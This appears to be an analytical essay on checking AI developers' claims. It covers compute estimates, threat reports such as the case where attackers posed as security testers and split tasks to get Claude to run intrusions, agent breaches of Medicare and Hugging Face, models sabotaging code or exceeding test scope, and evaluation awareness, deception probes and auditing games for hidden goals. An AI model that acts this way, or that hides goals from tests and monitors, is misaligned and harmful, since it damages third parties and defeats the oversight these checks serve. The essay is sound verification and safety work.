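Distillation can create a much larger gap between a model's abilities and its official compute total. Training a student model with 20 billion parameters to imitate a larger one on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the EU threshold. The EU also counts the compute used to generate any private training text for the student, but not the compute used to train the larger model, even if that was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

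A low training compute total does not show that a model is harmless, partly because distillation separates a model's abilities from the original training run, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out. *Beyond Training* lists other ways to get frontier abilities while staying under a compute threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The paper still describes thresholds as useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

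### When an estimate can settle the question

An estimate can show which side of a threshold a model is on if it is further from the threshold than the method's likely error. The results above give a rough guide:

| Basis of the estimate | Likely error | Too close to call at 10²⁵ | Too close to call at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full developer records | 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
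| Training cost, as in the Claude example | Up to a factor of 3.5 either way | 2.9 × 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Benchmark scores | Up to a factor of 5 either way | 2 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ |

By this standard, Epoch AI's benchmark estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3 Opus doesn't settle whether the model crossed the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B did cross it, if Meta's figures are roughly right. Any compute missing from those figures would have to exceed that of the main training run for the model to cross California's threshold.

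It is usually easier to show that a model is above a compute threshold than below it. If a developer says that its model used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but its own documents imply 3 × 10²⁵ for pre-training alone, an outsider can refute the claim without estimating the compute used for reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Confirming the claim would require an upper limit on all the compute that counts toward the threshold, including work on rented chips. That may be possible for a small company with few chips and no large cloud budget. For a large company, an estimate below the threshold is consistent with the claim but usually doesn't confirm it.

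Outside estimates of training compute matter most when a developer doesn't accept that a law applies to it. An estimate well above the law's threshold then gives a regulator good reason to ask for the developer's records. The exact compute total makes little difference to the duties of a company that has already notified the Commission or published the documents that California requires for a frontier model.

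Those records may not end the dispute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute behind a model, and that a developer could attribute some of it to other models or argue that it contributed little to the final one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act requires developers to document the computing resources used in training and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office could compare that information with chip logs and cloud bills, which the public has no right to see.

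## Checking reports of disrupted misuse and state-backed abuse

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish threat reports describing criminals, spies and propagandists whose accounts they have found and banned. The main evidence is the company's own logs, which outsiders can't see. The company also has a stake in what the reports say, because they show its safeguards catching misuse and can make its model look impressively capable.

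Most threat reports make five assertions, and any of them can be true while the others are false:

| Assertion | What could corroborate it | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts existed | Surviving posts, or matching data from another firm whose services the same people used | What the users asked the model to do |
| They did what the report describes | Victims, technical indicators, surviving posts and domains | Which steps involved the model |
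| The model made a material difference | Full logs, compared with the same group's earlier work | How well the group would have done with other tools |
| A named state was behind them | Government attribution, an indictment, or a security company's own finding | Whether the state gave orders or only knew |
| The ban stopped the activity | Domains, channels or apps that go quiet | Whether the people moved to another service |

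Technical indicators, or indicators of compromise, are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the files they left behind. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation that finds the same tools and computers in its own records can infer that the same campaign hit it. An indictment is only an accusation, but it names people and commits prosecutors to proving the case.

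Developers claim more in some attributions than in others. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI concludes that some accounts "very likely originated in Russia", which leaves open whether their users worked for the Russian state. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes an espionage group of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha. Two members were undergraduates. The group scouted foreign governments but concentrated its hands-on break-ins on targets inside China. That pattern could fit people working for a state, a security company or themselves.

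### Anthropic's November 2025 espionage case

The best-known threat report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic wrote that in mid-September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to try to break into the computer systems of roughly 30 targets. These included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the group, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

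The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking in. Claude mapped the networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work. It also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. This unflattering detail makes the report somewhat more credible.

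The 13-page report doesn't name victims, include logs or indicators of compromise, or explain how Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. Security researchers quickly objected. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report left little room for outside validation and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf", according to CyberScoop. The Stack quoted a consultant known as Kostas T, who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and doubted the 80% to 90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

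The missing indicators matter most for checking the claim that the intrusions happened as described. Without them, other organisations could not look for the same attackers in their own records, so they could neither protect themselves nor support Anthropic's account. Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques concerns whether Claude made a material difference. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but argues that having an AI coordinate them was new.

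The 80% to 90% figure doesn't settle that question, because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of tactical work. The report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the time was between about 86% (60 minutes out of 70) and 99% (240 out of 242). Its share of the commands could be higher. But a person who starts an ordinary automated scanner and comes back four hours later has also done very little of the work by either measure. A better test would compare how many targets the same people could attack with and without Claude.

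Anthropic also argues that a rate of several operations per second proves the AI was acting autonomously. That rate rules out a person typing each request, but not a script written in advance.

Other experts were more sympathetic. CyberScoop reports that some thought the case confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking, and Live Science says experts were divided over how autonomous the attack was. SC Media pointed out that victims may need to finish their own investigations before commenting, and that governments coordinate before publicly attributing an attack. It expected more clarity within days or weeks.

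Later public support has come mostly from Anthropic itself. Malpedia, a library of malware research, lists related articles under its entry for Anthropic's report, and the first ones are also Anthropic's. In September 2026, Anthropic called the case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is more cautious than the original wording. It added that every class of attacker it had investigated now used the same operating model, and that free software such as PentAGI reproduces much of it. Outsiders can download that software and test whether an AI can run an attack this way. A successful test would make the 2025 account more plausible, but it wouldn't show that GTG-1002 existed.

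The public evidence about the accounts and the intrusions is consistent with Anthropic's report, but outsiders can't check the Chinese state's role. The ban's effect is doubtful because Anthropic itself found signs that the attackers had given other teams access to victims' networks, and closing a Claude account doesn't remove intruders from those networks.

### What the 2026 reports disclose

Reports of influence operations are easier to check than reports of intrusions, because influence operations need an audience and so leave public traces. OpenAI's August 2026 report concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank whose website listed famous scholars and ranked countries by "sovereignty". OpenAI looked at 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. It names some of the originals, so anyone can repeat the comparison for those articles.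 Reporters can also contact the scholars. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that some researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

However, OpenAI states that its models did not generate those articles. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. The best-corroborated part of the report therefore doesn't involve ChatGPT, and the evidence linking the website to the Russian accounts still comes largely from OpenAI's records. OpenAI acknowledges that it couldn't determine how the Russian operators were connected to people in Israel who may have represented the institute. It also judged the impact to be small, with few views for a typical post.

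OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, came out in October and covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for impact, its highest rating so far for an operation it has disrupted. Yet in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior.

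Operators' reports to their bosses are useful evidence of what they intended, but operators have a reason to exaggerate their success, so an outside checker should look for the results they claimed. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names, and the news outlets that published them can confirm who submitted them. The Russians' research centre in Latin America employed local staff. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's view that these employees had "no idea" whom they worked for, so some may be willing to talk.

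A developer may also have a stake in the subject of a campaign. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) reproduces an edited picture of a data centre, posted on X by an account that was probably fake. OpenAI needs data centres, so outside confirmation is especially valuable when the company reports foreign interference in debates about them.

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives much more technical detail than the one from November 2025. For several cases, it lists indicators such as domains, network addresses and the names of malicious programs. In one scam, a company in China ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. Because Anthropic lists the apps, a researcher could look for archived store pages and users' complaints. Most victims of the hacking cases remain unnamed.

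Another case in the report has some corroboration from a second company. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that hijacked hotel Wi-Fi systems to put malware on guests' devices, and says Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. The two companies had different evidence, since Microsoft can observe attacks on its customers' devices and accounts, while Anthropic sees the instructions people give to Claude. This is far better support than the November 2025 case has received. However, it supports the claims about the method more than those about Claude's part in it, and Anthropic could have read Microsoft's report before interpreting its own logs.

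Anthropic also writes that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group already known to security researchers. A reader can compare the targets, language and tools in the two sets of reports, which nobody could do for GTG-1002.

### Accusations that Chinese companies copied US models

Some threat reports accuse other AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of "illicit distillation", meaning that they covertly trained their own models on Claude's answers. It published counts of exchanges for five of them:

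| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't reliably show who queried Claude most intensively. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

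Such an accusation again contains several assertions: that the exchanges took place, that the named company was behind them, that they improved its models, and that this was wrong. People on both sides often argue about the last one, which has no bearing on whether the exchanges happened. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who object that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg the company uses distillation to improve its models, but distinguished this from doing it without authorisation.

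The US government supports much of the accusation. On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies worded the state's role carefully. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. The agencies may have their own evidence, but if they relied on logs from the US developers, the advisory adds less support than it seems to.

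Other companies have also reported the practice. According to Just Security, Google's threat researchers documented similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's report, and DeepSeek did not reply to an enquiry sent outside office hours. However, China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper.

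One Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, offered a factual rebuttal in July, after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. Xian wrote that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, implying that 15 days was too short to train a frontier model. But Fable 5 first launched in June, and 1 July was the day Anthropic restored access after the export controls. A developer can also add distilled data late in training, without starting a new model. The timing is still a reason to doubt that Fable 5 explains most of K3's ability.

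The sources also differ on which models Moonshot used. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory lists 18 US models, including Fable 5. Anthropic refers mainly to its Opus models when describing Moonshot's campaign, and says the attempt on Fable was made by Zhipu, which gave up.

Anthropic made one accusation that outsiders could have tested at the time. It wrote that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If a provider publishes its model's weights, an auditor can use a method such as API-TAIL to look for answers from a different model. However, the auditor would need to imitate the customers whose requests are forwarded. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek forwarded only selected requests from people using coding tools such as Claude Code. An audit through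 DeepSeek's ordinary chat page would have missed this.

The advisory could make other outside checks harder. The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. A checker who sends thousands of scripted requests to measure a refusal rate may look like a distiller. If the developer doesn't recognise the checker as a researcher, its altered answers could corrupt the measurement without either of them knowing.

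### The missing denominator

Even a fully corroborated case doesn't show how much abuse a developer misses. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber abuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which its automated safeguards and investigators had found. Those accounts could be 90% of a total of about 920 abusive accounts, or 10% of a total of 8,320. A rise in bans can also mean either more abuse or better detection.

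The count may also include innocent users. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be harmless or abusive depending on the context. Stolen access makes detection harder still. Anthropic describes a political hacker who used only stolen keys for a month, so the requests appeared to come from legitimate customers.

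Anthropic's two counts of Alibaba's activity show how far a first figure can fall short. In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators in a letter that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, it reported over 151 million between May and July. At the reported peak of nearly 3 million a day, July could account for about 93 million at most. That leaves at least 58 million for May and June, twice the total in the letter. A surge in late June could explain the gap, since the letter's count must have stopped before the month ended, but Anthropic may also have found traffic it had missed.

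A developer could estimate the missing denominator from data it already has. Suppose automated safeguards had found 600 of the 832 accounts, investigators had found 300, and 68 were on both lists. If the two methods worked independently, the estimated total would be

600 × 300 / 68 ≈ 2,650

which would mean that Anthropic had caught about a third. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. In practice investigators often start from automated alerts, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

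Outsiders could test detection more directly by planting abusive accounts with the developer's permission. If the developer caught 20 of 50, its estimated detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 54%. The result would apply only to abusers about as careful as the testers.

The same problem affects reports that a model has seen little or no misuse. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the cases it described, apart from one distillation case. Their safeguards may explain this, but attackers also had much less time to misuse Fable 5, which launched in June, while the report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic also describes its cases as "the most notable and novel" rather than typical, so readers can't treat them as a representative sample of misuse.

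Counting bans also doesn't show whether the people behind the accounts stopped. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another US developer's model after Fable's safeguards hindered them. Outsiders can check some cases by watching whether the named websites and channels remain active, but if those go inactive, the operators might just have changed names.

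### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this evidence. Naming a victim can expose it to lawsuits or further attacks, and logs may contain innocent people's private data. Explaining how an investigator spotted an account helps other attackers avoid detection. Publishing a working prompt could also help attackers, as with jailbreak tests.

Indicators of compromise can also lose their value once they are public. The Russian group in Anthropic's September report used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it if they did. Publishing a file's fingerprint while such a group is active would show it what to change. This is a good reason to share indicators privately first, but a weaker reason to withhold them months later.

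Governments face the same risks and often publish details anyway. In August 2025, CISA and agencies from several countries released an advisory on Chinese state-sponsored hacking. The University of Melbourne article cites the advisory's detailed indicators as an example of what Anthropic's November report lacked. Anthropic has since shared more detail. In the dating-app case, it published the operator's domains and gave more sensitive information privately to Apple and Google.

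These reasons justify withholding victims' names, working prompts and exact detection rules, but not how the company calculated "80 to 90 percent", how many intrusions succeeded, or what general kind of evidence pointed to a state. A developer could publish all three without identifying a victim or helping an attacker. A government agency or security company could examine the logs, including the withheld details, and publish its own conclusion.

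### Incidents with outside witnesses

Two incidents caused by OpenAI's own agents in 2026 were easier to corroborate because each had an outside victim. In June, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

Hugging Face and the Australian government control the systems that the agents entered, so they can compare OpenAI's account with their own records of when the agents got in, what they reached and whether they came back. OpenAI also had little reason to invent two embarrassing incidents.

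A victim's records can't show why the agents in an attack acted as they did. METR needed evidence from OpenAI to investigate the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 700 agents had taken part.

Even when an incident has an outside victim, an outside account of it may come late. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the Australian government was not told of the June breach until September. Many incidents may have no outside victim, perhaps including most of the losses of control mentioned in California's complaint.

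## Testing claims about a model's goals

Hugging Face can use its records to check what OpenAI's agents did on its systems, but not what the same agents would do in another situation. Claims about a model's goals have to cover both. A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues without revealing it and that its developer did not intend. If a developer says it searched for hidden goals and found none, its records could confirm that. The claim that the model has no hidden goals is about what the model is disposed to do, and it can be false even if the search was honest and thorough.

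### How much a passed test shows

The argument for treating the two statements differently has four steps:

1. A behavioural test can reveal a hidden goal only if the model acts on the goal during the test.
2. A model that can tell it is being tested, and that would lose something by being caught, has a reason not to act on the goal then.
3. If it never slips, its test record looks the same as that of a model with no hidden goal.
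4. A result that is equally likely with or without a hidden goal is not evidence either way.

A real deceptive model might slip sometimes, so the value of a pass depends on how often. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden goal after a pass:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

Here *p* is the checker's probability before the test, *d* is the chance that a deceptive model passes, and *c* is the chance that a clean model passes. Suppose *p* is 5%, and *c* is 98% because a clean model occasionally makes a mistake that looks like deception.

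| Chance that a deceptive model passes | Probability of a hidden goal after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 21% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 68% |

Passing a test is little evidence that a model isn't deceptive if 90% of deceptive models would also pass, but it is much stronger evidence if only 20% would. A checker should therefore ask the developer how often its test catches models known to have a hidden goal, because even a perfect score is hard to interpret without that rate.

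### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu, who made the indistinguishability argument in May 2026, call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence offered doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. "The model has no hidden goals" is fragile for the second reason if its only support is a set of passed tests, even if anyone can repeat them.

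They don't object to behavioural testing in general. Their table of claim types separates the cases:

| Claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness is within stated bounds | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

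Seth and Sankarapu also coded 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and company frameworks. For each one, they compared the access that its accepted evidence seems to require with the access that independent evaluators usually get. Three were red, meaning that evaluators don't have the necessary access at any scale: California's SB 53, its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, and a group of articles in the EU's AI Act. Sixteen were amber, meaning that special access arrangements could close the gap. Singapore's testing framework was part green and part amber, because behavioural tests can measure most of what it covers. A UN resolution received no code.

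Seth and Sankarapu's coding of the 21 instruments is less reliable than it looks. SB 53 explicitly asks for transparency and incident reports, but Seth and Sankarapu infer that such reports mean little unless the developer can rule out hidden objectives. They checked only four of the instruments against the primary text. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they wrongly write that it dropped civil penalties. They also mention four red rows, but their table has three. Their inventory is better read as an argument about what these laws assume than as a measurement.

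### Whether behavioural evidence adds up

One reply is that small amounts of evidence accumulate. If a deceptive model has a 90% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, ten passes lower the probability of a hidden goal from 5% to about 2.2%, and fifty lower it to less than 0.1%. Aviation regulators also rely on accumulated testing. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, but nobody has a comparable list of failures and conditions for AI models.

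The independence assumption matters more, I think, than the comparison with aircraft.

If a model can recognize every test by the same clue, passing one means it will pass them all, so fifty passes are no better evidence than one. Passing many tests is therefore good evidence that a model lacks goals that would show up in some ordinary situation, but poor evidence that it lacks a goal it acts on only when it believes nobody is checking.

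Public use helps outsiders check claims about a model's goals because the model is less likely to mistake it for a test. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

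The absence of known incidents depends on how well people have looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins to real systems but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic found that one only in August. It happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's remark about public use, but METR could not have taken it into account. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and it may share blind spots with the models it was checking.

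Behavioural tests are much better at refuting claims about a model's goals than at confirming them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

A model's actions in a test can refute a claim about its conduct, but refuting a claim about its goals takes more evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. This refutes any claim that Mythos 5 reliably stays within an assignment. It doesn't establish a hidden goal,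 because the model may have been pursuing the assigned one by unacceptable means. The number of runs also matters. With the same failure rate, an evaluator who stopped after five runs would have seen no problem 31% of the time.

A checker can tell a goal from a mistake by writing pairs of tasks that differ only in whether misconduct would serve the suspected goal. To test for a goal of avoiding replacement, half the tasks might involve code for the model's successor and the other half similar code for an unrelated program. If the model sabotages 16 of 400 successor tasks and four of 400 unrelated ones, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. General carelessness would affect both groups equally, so the gap would suggest that something about the successor matters. Equal rates would be evidence against this goal but not against others.

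### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, makes the indistinguishability argument a practical problem as well as a logical possibility. The UK institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improved scores could reflect either better training or a better ability to recognise tests.

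OpenAI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra and Transluce's experiment with different kinds of user also suggest that the problem already exists. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results and noted some minor misconduct that the assessment had missed.

If a model misbehaves in a share *r* of real situations, but recognises a share *a* of tests and always behaves well in those, its measured rate of misconduct is *r*(1 − *a*). By the rule of three, 300 test runs without misconduct rule out a measured rate above about 1%. If the model recognises 95% of the tests, it could still misbehave in 20% of real situations.

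Outsiders can check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test by running the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one made to resemble ordinary work. More misconduct in the realistic version would show that the test scores are too favourable. If the rates of misconduct match, either recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour or the model has recognised both versions as tests. Counting how often the model mentions being tested doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

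### Auditing games and deception probes

An auditing game can measure how often an investigation catches a hidden goal. Organisers train a model to have such a goal, and teams that don't know what it is try to find it. Seth and Sankarapu cite a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which the planted goal was to exploit errors in the programs that scored the model's answers during training. Three of the four teams found the goal, and the team that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data.

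The result supports giving outsiders deeper access, but it doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. Searching training documents for an odd pattern takes different skills from reading activations, and a developer could allow one without the other.

Three successes are also too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. If teams with full access found such goals only 37% of the time, all three would still succeed about 5% of the time. With a 37% catch rate, an audit that found nothing would lower an initial 5% probability of a hidden goal only to about 3.2%, even if auditors never reported a hidden goal in a model without one. All three teams investigated the same model, so the game provides little evidence about how they would do with a different goal.

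A deception probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations from honest and deceptive answers, much like the classifiers Casper and colleagues suggested for detecting pandering. Seth and Sankarapu report that probes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) scored between 0.96 and 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on realistic scenarios of concealment. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones.

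Even at those rates, most flags would be wrong if deception were rare. If ten of 10,000 answers were deceptive, a probe would catch nine or ten and wrongly flag about 100. The probe would still help an investigator a lot, since they could read about 110 answers instead of 10,000.

A probe detects deception in the answer it examines, so it may find nothing if a model has a goal that becomes active only under some untested condition. Probes also learn from examples that researchers have chosen, and a model's own deception may look different from those examples inside the model.

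Sparse autoencoders, another internal method, try to break activations into features that people can understand. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which these autoencoders performed worse than simple probes or no better than random baselines. They also concede that a probe can give the same result every time without measuring what matters, and that a developer could train a model to score well on the probe.

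Seth and Sankarapu propose requiring three kinds of internal evidence to agree. A verifier would test a probe, use activation patching (replacing some activations to see which parts of the model cause a behaviour), and compare the model before and after safety training. The verifier would set the pass marks beforehand and publish the outcome either way. Seth and Sankarapu think the first two methods are feasible in secure computing environments for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models. The pilot is narrower than the problem that motivates it, because it accepts only claims that a model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to help make bioweapons, and so excludes the claim that a model has no hidden goals.

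### How planted goals differ from natural ones

Auditing games and probes both depend on examples made by researchers. A planted goal can resemble a natural one in content. For example, a model could plausibly learn to exploit scoring errors without anyone intending it, because ordinary training rewards high scores. The way the goal is planted is less realistic, because organisers usually use training material written for the purpose. Auditors with access to the data can look for that material, whereas a goal that emerged from millions of ordinary training tasks might have no distinctive source.

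Auditors in an auditing game also know that there is probably something to find, and they can stop once they find it. In a real audit, they may be looking for a goal that doesn't exist, or may find one and miss another. Success in a game therefore probably overstates how well a method would find a goal that arose naturally. Failure is more informative, because if a method misses a planted goal, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler one.

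### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains one of the most detailed public arguments a developer has made about its own models. It describes the situation on 15 July 2026, and its section on misalignment mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, so behavioural evidence can apparently change a developer's own risk estimate.

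The argument has to be indirect because Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model and states that such a computation need not be observable. Under this definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values.

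The report divides the main risk into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (present across a broad range of inputs), and unknown misalignment that is context-dependent (confined to conditions that training and tests could miss). For each kind,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Eight claims support the overall rating. The public can't use Model 2 but can use Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards.

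| Anthropic's claim | Main support | What a member of the public could test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Weak performance in tests of unwritten reasoning and concealed action | Similar tests on Fable 5 |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The examples seen so far were not catastrophic | Whether published incidents fit that description |
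| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, the training process and an alignment assessment | Fable 5's conduct across many ordinary tasks |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the same arguments, and limits on what the models can carry out | Fable 5's conduct in chosen contexts, but not in all of them |
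| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Monitoring, mainly of internal use | Nothing directly |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Limited confidence in the same safeguards | Nothing directly |
| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | A list of eight routes to catastrophe | Whether real incidents fit the list |
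| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of hiding a backdoor, and a lack of motive | Nothing directly |

Most of the argument depends on the first claim. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that several later claims treat the absence of detected misconduct as evidence that there is none. That inference is sound only if the models can't conceal much.

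Suppose Claim 1 is 90% likely to be true, and the chance that severe misalignment has gone undetected is 1% if it is true and 20% if it is false. The overall chance is then 2.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%), and more than two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why extra evidence for Claim 1 would be more useful than extra evidence for most of the other claims.

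Anyone can test part of the claim that Fable 5 can't do much reasoning without leaving a record. A checker could give it problems that need several steps, allow it to write only the final answer, and increase the number of steps until it fails. Good results on long problems would count against the claim. Poor results would be consistent with it, though a model might also fail on purpose to hide what it can do.

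Four arguments support Claim 3, but they are not independent. The argument from earlier models holds only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, so it relies on Claim 1. Another argument is that misconduct by deliberately misaligned models was easy to detect, which again depends on whether planted goals resemble natural ones. According to the LessWrong summary, Anthropic became less confident in this argument after the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't examine the training process at all.

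The last of the four relies on an alignment assessment that Anthropic considers only partly undermined by evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz objects that this awareness would undermine the assessment most when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters. He still thinks Claim 3 is probably true, because a pervasive problem would be hard to miss. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

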